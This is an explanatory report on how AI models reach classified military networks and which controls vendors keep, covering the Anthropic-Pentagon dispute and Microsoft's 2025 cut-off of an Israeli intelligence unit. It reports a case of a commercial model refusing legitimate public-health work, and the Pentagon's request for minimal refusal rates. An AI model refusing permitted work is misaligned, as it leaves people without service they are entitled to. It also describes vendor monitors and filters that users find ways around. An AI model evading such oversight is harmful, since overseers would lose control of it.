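# Usage restrictions and termination rights in defense and intelligence AI contracts

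## How AI models reach classified networks and which controls a vendor can keep

Developers of frontier AI models, large general-purpose systems such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, now supply them to the US military and intelligence agencies. When an ordinary business customer uses such a model over the internet, the developer can watch for misuse, block a request or close the account. But much military and intelligence work happens on classified networks, which are not connected to the public internet and which a vendor's ordinary staff cannot access. Before selling a model for use on these networks, a developer has to settle what the customer may do with it, how violations would be discovered, and whether the developer can still withdraw. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since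 September 2025) had a dispute over these terms, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). All four were prototype other transaction agreements, a defense contract form largely exempt from ordinary procurement rules. OpenAI's appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). The department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic's, Google's and one for AIQ Phase LLC, apparently xAI's contracting entity. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to each company at signing.

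### Routes onto a government network

The awards paid for prototypes and did not by themselves put a model on a classified network. Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's technology was still the only one of the four in use on classified networks, because Anthropic had partnered with Palantir, a data analytics company with approval for classified work.

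How much control a vendor keeps over its model depends partly on how secret the work is. The Pentagon sorts cloud systems into impact levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, level 6 covers information up to secret, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, and level 7 is higher still. At level 5, a vendor can simply run its model as a service. Google Cloud (2025) announced that Gemini for Government, hosted in Google's commercial cloud, would be the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, which has 3 million potential users. Google's technical position there is similar to its position with a large bank.

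AI models have usually reached classified networks through a platform partner, a contractor or cloud company that already has the clearances and software in place. Anthropic said in 2025 that Palantir had built Claude into "mission workflows on classified networks", and that its Claude Gov models, made for national security customers, ran on infrastructure from Amazon Web Services. An analyst working in Palantir's Maven Smart System could use Claude without dealing with Anthropic. The arrangement also adds a party to the agreements between the vendor and the military. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the designation, the platform partners are the ones who agree to Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work. Palantir is also the main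 channel for Anthropic's models into the UK Ministry of Defence, according to Rosen in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*.

A developer can also contract with the military directly and operate the model itself in a cloud approved for secret work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which the model runs only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety software around it and OpenAI engineers with security clearances on hand. Even a direct supplier may need another company's data center. When OpenAI signed, its models were not yet available on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. The U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* later listed the Pentagon's suppliers for levels 6 and 7. The list includes both model developers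 (OpenAI, Google, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI) and companies that mainly provide clouds or chips (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and NVIDIA).

The remaining route is to run a copy of the model on disconnected hardware. The customer receives the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, and runs them on machines in its own building. Google sells a version of its cloud for this purpose, and ExecutiveBiz's *Google Expands AI Use for Productivity, Cybersecurity in Government at Next 25* reported that customers could now run Gemini on it. Developers of open-weight models go further and let anyone download the weights.

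A vendor's control over its model depends less on whether a cloud company or an army owns the machines than on who has permission to log in to them. Claude Gov ran on a cloud, but Anthropic could not access it once it was on the Pentagon's systems.

### Five controls

A developer can try to keep five kinds of control, however its model reaches a classified network. Each relies on a different mix of contract terms and technology, and a closed network weakens some more than others.

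| Control | Rests on | When the network is closed to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy: a list of forbidden uses | Contract | Still binding, but the vendor can neither enforce it nor spot a breach |
| Usage visibility: seeing or auditing what the customer does | Both: a right to look, and a channel that carries the data | Gone, unless cleared vendor staff work inside |
| Safety stack: filters and monitors around the model | Both: working software, and a promise to leave it running | Frozen as delivered, unless someone inside can update it |
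| New versions | Both: terms for delivery, and the customer's need for the vendor's next model | The vendor can withhold the next version but cannot change or recall the installed one |
| Ending service | Both: a termination right, and a means of cutting access | The right survives and the means does not |

Much of the public evidence for the right-hand column comes from the California ruling. Anthropic won there but lost its other case in September (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The technical facts rest on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, who is not a neutral witness, but the government did not rebut them.

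A usage policy is a promise by the customer. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare that later became the company's red lines. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. OpenAI similarly required every use in its 2025 pilot to comply with its usage policies. Such promises are hard to enforce even when the facts are known. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Metz that a violation may not be obvious, because people can argue over whether a given use amounts to mass surveillance. Rosen, who directs a technology policy program at Oxford, thinks that companies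 relied on usage policies because governments had no clear framework of their own, and that contracts are a poor substitute for one.

A vendor that cannot see how its model is used can rarely make that argument. Claude Gov came with a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts. The effect showed in the spring of 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren and said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

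Company engineers who work alongside military users can partly replace a data feed to the vendor. OpenAI's amended agreement of February 27, 2026, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, provides for company engineers inside military commands. An engineer who helps a unit use a model will see some of what the unit does with it, though surely not everything. The agreement also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out in full. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this proves little, because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

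A safety stack acts on requests as they arrive. It usually consists of classifiers, which judge whether a request or an answer falls into a forbidden category, and monitors, which keep a record. In the commercial version of Claude, these safeguards can sometimes stop an exchange, but the Claude Gov monitor could not. OpenAI, by contrast, claims "full discretion" over its stack and the ability to run and update classifiers inside the classified deployment. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees before the signing that the government would let the company build its own stack.

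Updating matters because users find new ways around a filter, so one that is never updated becomes less effective. But even with updates, if a user asks a model to sort a table of phone locations, a classifier cannot determine whose phones they are, under what legal authority someone collected the data, or what will happen to the sorted list. Metz makes the broader point that guardrails do not always work as designed, and that even when they do, a model's output can still be used for surveillance.

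To change a large language model's behavior in any deep way, the developer must train a replacement, and on the Pentagon's networks the customer tests that replacement before anyone uses it. Ordinary software, by contrast, can be patched overnight. A vendor therefore cannot quietly degrade or repair a model that is already installed. If Anthropic or Google found a dangerous flaw in one, it could warn the customer, offer a successor and wait. Withholding a successor gives the vendor real leverage, but it works slowly because the old model keeps running and only falls behind newer ones.

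### Ending a contract, switching a model off, and refusal

Public debate about the power to end service tends to run together a termination right, a technical shut-off and a trained refusal.

A termination right is a matter of contract law. OpenAI says that it could end its agreement if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". Metz reports Rozenshtein's view that the company can at most cancel service and sue for damages, and cannot compel the government to comply with the agreement. Cancellation ends access if the developer hosts the model. If the customer holds a copy, its legal permission to use the model may lapse, but the file stays on the government's machine until someone in the government deletes it.

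A technical shut-off is the ability to stop the model, regardless of the contract's terms. A vendor that hosts the service has this ability even if it has promised never to use it. Once the vendor has delivered a copy to the customer, it cannot stop that copy, even if the contract entitles it to. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once it was on the Pentagon's systems. A platform partner or cloud host may well be able to stop a model when its developer cannot.

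Trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests. The developer instills it during training, and it remains part of the weights on any machine, connected or not. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help rank targets for drone strikes. Trained refusal is not among the five controls because the vendor sets it once, before delivery, and does not decide how to handle individual requests afterward. It can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial Claude it was using refused some prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

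For a military this is the most immediate obstacle of the three, and the Pentagon evidently tried to reduce it. The Intercept obtained a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and the signed agreement does not contain it. The Pentagon agrees, although a government lawyer had at first confirmed that the document was the signed version. The request seems fairly well established, but it is harder to know what OpenAI accepted instead, because the government redacted the corresponding passage of the later agreement.

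Confusing contractual limits with technical control has had consequences. In the memorandum that justified the action against Anthropic, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described the company's contract terms as an attempt to gain "an operational veto". But a clause in a usage policy cannot itself block a use of the model as it happens. Michael also warned that Anthropic might try to disable the model during operations, which is a claim about technology and needs different evidence. Google's contract reportedly gives the company no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", but that wording does not show whether Google would be technically able to interfere.

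A refusal, a sudden shut-off and a termination look the same to an officer at a screen, who gets no answer in any of these cases, but the remedies differ. After a refusal, the officer can rephrase the request or try another model. A sudden shut-off requires an immediate substitute. Termination would normally leave time to switch, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon transfer its work to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong vendor.

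### Why each side cares

Developers want these controls partly to prevent uses they consider wrong and partly to deal with faults in the models themselves. Language models can give answers their makers did not intend, and the danger grows when a model acts with little supervision. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that, in surveillance, it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. A list of forbidden uses does little to address such faults. The developer needs something like a product recall, which requires learning of the fault and then taking the faulty version out of service. On a closed network, it can do neither without the customer's cooperation.

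The military fears losing a tool it has come to depend on when it needs that tool most. In a court declaration of March 17, 2026, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could reach a deployed model, but the worry is still reasonable wherever a vendor hosts the service. A developer that can withdraw a defective model can also withdraw a sound one, and a commander has no good way of knowing in advance how the company will use that power. Michael has also objected on principle. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes him as saying that the military's rules and policies cannot lie in the hands of one company.

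A customer with several suppliers depends less on any one of them. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters in September 2026 that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". By then, he said, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors. Spreading the work also weakens the bargaining position of any developer that wants to keep limits, since a rival can replace it. Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) cited a press report that Pentagon officials hoped the May 2026 agreements would push Anthropic to give up its reservations about "any lawful use". The letter also complained that the Pentagon had not shown Congress or the public what the eight companies had signed.

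## Microsoft's 2025 cut-off of an Israeli intelligence unit, and allied purchases of disconnected systems

On September 25, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense. This was about six months before Emil Michael told a court that Anthropic might shut off its model. Press reports identified the customer as Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, whose work resembles that of the US National Security Agency. The dispute was mostly about stored data and only partly about AI. Because the data was stored on Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud, the company had both a contract to invoke and the technical means to enforce it.

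### What the reports alleged

The Israeli military's use of Microsoft products grew quickly during the war in Gaza. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found that its use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times the level before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The data it kept on Microsoft's servers doubled, passing 13.6 petabytes by July 2024. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, the military's top information technology officer, said in a presentation that the war had strained the military's own servers and made it more reliant on outside suppliers.

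On August 6, 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call jointly published a more specific allegation. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes how Unit 8200 moved recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank onto Azure. It draws on 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked Microsoft documents. According to the article, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customized area within Azure. This let the unit store the calls of millions of people, up from the tens of thousands it had marked as suspects. Sources described the project's goal as "a million calls an hour."

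The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. That much storage could hold about 200 million hours of audio, but dozens of Israeli army units buy Azure services, and the documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. The Guardian later put the archive of intercepted calls at up to 8,000 terabytes, in an article the Irish Examiner reprinted as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

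Three Israeli intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it found the excuse in the archive. Several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. These accounts are all anonymous, and Microsoft confirmed none of them in its later findings. The claims about storage have firmer support because they rest on documents as well as interviews.

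Microsoft replied that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that the company had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military went further, denying in a statement to +972 Magazine after publication that Microsoft was helping it store or process data, or had ever done so. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement of May 15 (Microsoft, 2025), which had already listed Azure cloud services and language translation among the things the company sold to the ministry.

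### What the terms forbade

On paper, the ministry was an ordinary commercial customer, bound by Microsoft's standard terms. The Acceptable Use Policy for Microsoft's online services bars any use that breaks the law and any use "to violate the rights of others." Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* more specifically bars unlawful surveillance, as well as ongoing surveillance of a person through their personal data without their valid consent. Read literally, the consent rule would exclude nearly all signals intelligence, because agencies do not ask their targets for consent.

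Microsoft enforced a narrower restriction, publicly citing "mass surveillance of civilians", which it said its standard terms prohibit. This still allowed a good deal of intelligence work, and Microsoft did not have to decide whether Israel's interception was lawful. The Israeli military maintains that it operates in accordance with international law and would certainly have disputed a finding that the interception was unlawful.

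The terms also allow Microsoft to suspend a service over a violation, but only as far as is reasonably necessary, and with reasonable notice unless it believes it must act at once. They also state that the services are not designed for uses in which an interruption could cause death or serious injury. If the intelligence unit used Azure to warn of attacks, as its defenders say, that is roughly the kind of use this disclaimer covers.

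### An investigation that did not open the files

Microsoft had already looked into the matter. After interviewing dozens of employees and reviewing documents, it reported in May that it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also said it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government clouds run by other companies.

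Neither limitation explains why the review missed the recordings, which were reportedly in Microsoft's own data centers. Part of the reason is that Microsoft, by its own rule, does not read customers' content in this kind of investigation. A vendor that hosts a service is technically able to read that content, but a cloud company that did so whenever a newspaper made an allegation would soon lose customers such as banks and hospitals. Usage visibility, one of the five controls a developer can try to keep, was therefore weak here even though Microsoft owned the machines.

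On August 15, nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft announced a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling, assisted by a technical consultancy. The investigators worked from Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Investigators can use such records to determine how much storage a customer bought, in which country, which AI services it used, and what Microsoft's engineers wrote to each other about the project, but not whether a given file is a recording of a civilian's phone call.

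The findings were correspondingly narrow. Smith wrote that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He did not explicitly say that the unit had carried out mass surveillance. But according to the Guardian's sources, Microsoft privately told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated the company's terms of service. The final report kept the same factual findings, and The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that nobody examined what the data contained.

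Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company's privacy commitments prevented it from accessing. Microsoft acted to enforce its terms after learning of the suspected breach from journalists, who had learned of it from people inside the Israeli intelligence services and from leaked Microsoft documents.

Some of Microsoft's employees may have known enough to raise the alarm much earlier. According to the leaked documents, Unit 8200 told the company it intended to move up to 70 percent of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. An intelligence source told the reporters that staff at the Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told what the files were, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Some engineers on the project were veterans of the unit.

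Microsoft's headquarters evidently came to doubt what its Israeli subsidiary was telling it. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, from May 2026, reports that a team sent from abroad had examined the subsidiary's dealings with the defense establishment, especially the reliability of its reports to global management. The subsidiary's general manager, Alon Haimovich, then left abruptly, along with several other executives. Microsoft would not comment on the report and referred to an earlier statement that Haimovich was stepping down after four years.

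In June 2026 Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* closed the inquiry with five changes to the company's procedures. They include stricter review of national security contracts before signing, periodic checks on whether the work under a contract has changed, an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, and a review of how the company oversees security clearances outside the United States. Microsoft does not say what prompted the clearance review. A plausible reason is that an engineer cleared by a foreign government may be forbidden to tell the employer what the customer is doing. If so, a vendor learns less than it might expect from placing cleared staff with a customer, because they may not be free to report what they see.

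### What Microsoft disabled, and where the data went

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions and the cloud storage and AI services attached to them. It did not end its relationship with the ministry, and it described the step as a suspension in its final report. The company discussed the decision with Israeli officials and gave them a chance to show that their use had complied with the terms. Its cybersecurity work continued, and as of June 2026 it was still supplying the ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI services such as translation.

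Unit 8200 had probably moved most of the archive before Microsoft acted. The Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article and about seven weeks before the announcement. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put it on Amazon Web Services. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's questions, and Microsoft's final report cites only press reports for the planned transfer. Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* reports that Israeli military officials also said the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost nothing.

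A later court case complicates that claim. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* described filings in the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the October 7 attack. Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, had given the FBI six recordings of his calls. It later told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. The defense asked the court to halt authentication of the recordings. This is a single news report about a filing, and it does not show that anyone deleted the files. Both accounts could be true if the unit copied what it needed for intelligence work and left behind originals that were needed only as court evidence.

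The cut-off therefore seems to have done Israel some harm, though much less than losing the archive would have. It did not erase the recordings, and nothing suggests that it stopped the interception of calls. Public pressure and a formal review gave the customer weeks of warning, enough time to copy stored data to another provider. But a customer cannot take a hosted AI model with it, so when Microsoft disabled the AI services, the unit had to find substitutes. It is not publicly known how hard that was.

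### How staff, campaigners and Israel responded

Employees had been protesting for months. One engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference in May 2025, and in July, 60 investors holding $80 million in shares demanded a review of how Microsoft monitors customers who misuse its AI tools. Activists later occupied Smith's office, and the company fired four employees, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*. The staff campaign No Azure for Apartheid called the September decision "significant and unprecedented" but complained that Microsoft had disabled only a small subset of services to one unit, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. In a letter published in October, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups asked the company to suspend any business that contributed to abuses by Israeli government bodies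 (Human Rights Watch, *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses*, 2025).

The Israeli military made no official comment at first. Unnamed officials told Israeli outlets that the decision did not damage operational capabilities. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* argued that losing the ability to store the calls could harm national security, because the system helped the military catch conversations about planned attacks. These positions are hard to reconcile unless the replacement storage was already working.

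The Israeli Justice Ministry had already warned in a 2022 opinion that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Some people in Unit 8200 also disliked keeping sensitive material abroad, but Sariel went ahead. One source said buying servers would have been considerably cheaper.

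### A contract that forbids the vendor to suspend

Israel had already tried to rule out such a cut-off in the contract for its main government cloud, Project Nimbus, which Google and Amazon won in 2021. Microsoft had bid for Nimbus and lost, so the Nimbus terms didn't cover its dealings with the ministry. A Guardian investigation based on leaked documents, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, found that Google and Amazon may not suspend or withdraw Israel's access even if it breaks their terms of service. Israeli officials wanted the clause because they feared that the companies might give in to employees or shareholders. According to *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a +972 report republished by The Wire, the ban holds even if the companies change their policies. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations.

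If Unit 8200 did move its archive to Amazon, and if Nimbus covers that use, the data went to a supplier that had promised not to suspend service as Microsoft did. The Israel Democracy Institute is still concerned, because Nimbus runs on Google's and Amazon's infrastructure and remains subject to their acceptable use clauses. The leaked terms suggest that the companies gave up suspension, the main sanction for breaching those clauses. But the institute is right about the infrastructure, because a host can suspend a service despite promising not to, and a foreign court or government might order it to.

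### Systems the vendor cannot reach

In September 2025, before Microsoft announced its decision, the UK Ministry of Defence agreed to buy the air-gapped version of Google's cloud in a contract reported at £400 million. In November 2025, NATO's Communications and Information Agency signed a contract for the same product to serve the alliance's joint analysis and training center in Poland. Air-gapped equipment runs at a site the customer chooses, with no outside connection, so Google lacks the technical means to disable it remotely as Microsoft disabled the Azure subscriptions.

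Someone from the customer, a local contractor or Google has to install each update on site. Neither buyer appears to have said publicly who does this. If Google staff did, the company would regain some of the access it loses when the system is disconnected.

In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that publishes the weights of many of its models. The agreement gives the French forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services on infrastructure under French control. The ministry's defense AI agency oversees the agreement. Nationally hosted systems are not necessarily disconnected, and the announcement leaves unclear whether Mistral's engineers can log in to the servers.

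None of the three buyers appears to have published its clauses on forbidden uses, suspension or termination, the terms that would matter most in a dispute. It is therefore not publicly known whether Google or Mistral can object to a particular military use, or whether either has made a promise like the one in Nimbus. Google's later agreement with the Pentagon does not show what these contracts say, because each customer negotiates its own terms.

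The British contract came before Microsoft cut off the Israeli unit, and no public evidence connects the other two purchases with the cut-off. Governments also have older reasons to keep secret data on isolated machines, above all the fear of espionage. Yotam Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, did predict that if companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, particularly foreign ones.

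All three buyers still depend on a private company for security fixes and newer models, so the purchases also do not amount to the retreat that Berger describes. France's supplier, however, is subject to French law.

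## The contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and how it broke down

When Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, it applied its standard commercial terms on servers it ran itself. Anthropic, by contrast, had written special terms for government customers and could not access the machines running Claude for the Pentagon. It also did not cut anyone off. The relationship broke down because Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions in its contract that the Pentagon had at first accepted but later wanted removed.

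### The original terms

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the March 2026 ruling in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic. The Claude Gov models followed in March 2025. Anthropic had trained them to work with classified documents, which the commercial version may refuse to handle. A government addendum loosened the usage policy for these models, and by January 2026 the Pentagon could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work.

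The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare stayed in place throughout. Lethal autonomous warfare roughly means the use of weapons that find and kill people without a human decision. Both bans were originally part of a broader set of restrictions and became red lines only when Anthropic began to give up the rest. The surveillance ban covers only Americans, so it probably would not have prohibited a program like Unit 8200's, aimed at a population abroad.

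Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its lawsuit in Washington, says that the Pentagon did not object to these terms and kept expanding its use of Claude. This is Anthropic's own account, but the California court read the record similarly, and the government's conduct is consistent with it. While the restrictions were in force, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches. None of this proves that senior officials had studied the usage policy. The platform partners had agreed to it, and people who vet a supplier's security may have little reason to read its list of forbidden uses.

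### From GenAI.mil to the January memorandum

In September 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform. The Pentagon now told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The demand covered every version of Claude, so it also reopened the terms for classified work.

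*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) noted that by late February 2026, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* described Anthropic as the last of its peers not to supply the new network.

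Anthropic's Amodei and the Pentagon's Michael began exchanging emails and draft contract language on December 4, 2025. Amodei explained why he wanted limits, and Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later swore that the talks had stayed "cordial and amicable" through February 27, and Michael did not dispute this in his own declarations.

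On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum on AI. In a section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI' at the DoW", he promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Rozenshtein reports that officials had 180 days to do this, which would have run out in early July.

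The memorandum turned a negotiating position into a rule for the whole department. Michael could still discuss wording with Amodei, but keeping Anthropic's two bans would now have required an exception to the secretary's order. Other suppliers would presumably have asked for the same exception.

Amodei replied on January 15, explaining in detail the guardrails he proposed. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models, including "their capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts operations.

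### What Anthropic conceded, and what it would not

During the talks, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions and accept all lawful uses with two exceptions. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation. He also said he would respect a decision to choose another vendor and offered to help with an orderly transition.

According to Heck's declaration, Anthropic proposed a sentence stating that the license gave it no "right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making". Google's later contract reportedly contains nearly the same words. If Heck's account is right, Anthropic had offered to renounce in writing the veto that Hegseth later accused it of seeking. But the proposed sentence would have been in tension with the two bans, since each could forbid something the law allows.

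Anthropic opposed using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it was not convinced by its training and testing that the model was reliable enough. A mistake could kill American service members or civilians. This objection is to present models, and in principle it could cease to apply if a later model were more reliable.

The case against mass surveillance also rested partly on reliability, since a model could accidentally break civil liberties laws by collecting more data than its user intended. But Amodei also argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies have bought commercial location data without a warrant. Each purchase may be lawful, and the records were of limited use when people had to sort through them, but a model could turn them into files on millions of people. If Amodei is right, a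 promise to obey the law would not rule out the surveillance Anthropic feared, and a more reliable model would make the problem worse.

Anthropic also told the court that dropping these limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Better models or new laws would not obviously remove that objection.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon maintained that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or in developing autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, The Durango Herald reported. If so, the dispute seems odd, because Anthropic was asking the military to give up things it had no plans to do.

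The Pentagon objected mainly to a company making the decision at all. It said that it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". According to Fortune (2026), Michael said that an AI company cannot sell to the Department of War and then not let it "do Department of War things". The objection rests on a serious argument about accountability. Congress writes the laws that bind the military, and voters choose the president who commands it. Anthropic's usage policy would have bound officials beyond what the law requires, though nobody elected the company.

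The restrictions also created practical difficulties, even for a military that meant to respect them. Lawyers would have had to check borderline uses against a private contract as well as the law, and if several suppliers set their own restrictions, the same use could have been allowed with one model and prohibited with another.

The Pentagon had also come to depend on Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how defense leaders realized how indispensable Anthropic was and saw the risk of losing access to it. A restriction matters more when the customer has no alternative, which helps explain why the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's terms while Claude was new and fought them once its work relied on the model.

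The two bans would probably have changed little in the Pentagon's daily work, at least in the near term. Officials denied wanting the forbidden uses, and Anthropic had no technical means of preventing them. But the outcome mattered a great deal to both sides as a precedent. Other developers could demand their own exceptions if Anthropic kept its two. If Anthropic lost them, its most sensitive customer would have shown that the company's firmest limits were negotiable.

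The Pentagon had strong grounds for refusing the terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against it on almost everything else, but wrote that the choice of AI product is the department's to make and that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the department could stop using Claude.

### The call in real time

Michael later justified the action against Anthropic in a memorandum that also relied on two episodes outside the written terms. One was the company's alleged demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

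Michael traced this to the December 4 meeting. In a March 24, 2026 declaration, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to seek an exception to a red line. In a social media post, he wrote that 15 people had heard Amodei say he might allow an exception if missiles were about to kill millions of Americans.

Heck swore that Anthropic had never asked for an approval role. Michael answered that she had been present for only 20 minutes during four months of negotiations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions apart from its usage policy. But it decided the case on written evidence, without a trial where lawyers could have cross-examined either witness.

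The two accounts may well describe the same remark. If a contract bans a use but the vendor will make exceptions, the customer has to ask for them, and quickly in an emergency. Amodei could have meant to show flexibility, while Michael heard that an officer facing a missile attack would have to call Anthropic for permission. The Pentagon had good reason to reject such a procedure, as any military would.

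The call would still not have been a veto in practice, because Claude would have kept working for an officer who skipped it. It is also doubtful that shooting down a missile counts as lethal autonomous warfare. The two sides were trading drafts, and a careful definition might have excluded this case.

### The question about the Maduro operation

In his memorandum, Michael also complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. The court's account does not name the operation, but press reports connect the incident with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. A Lawfare podcast recounted reports that the military had used Claude in the operation and that questions from people at Anthropic had caused alarm in the Pentagon.

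In a March 17 declaration, Michael described a smaller incident than the memorandum suggests, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software, presumably Palantir. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, thought the operation wrong or unlawful, or meant something else. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use. Before the government acted against Anthropic, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. The government does not dispute this.

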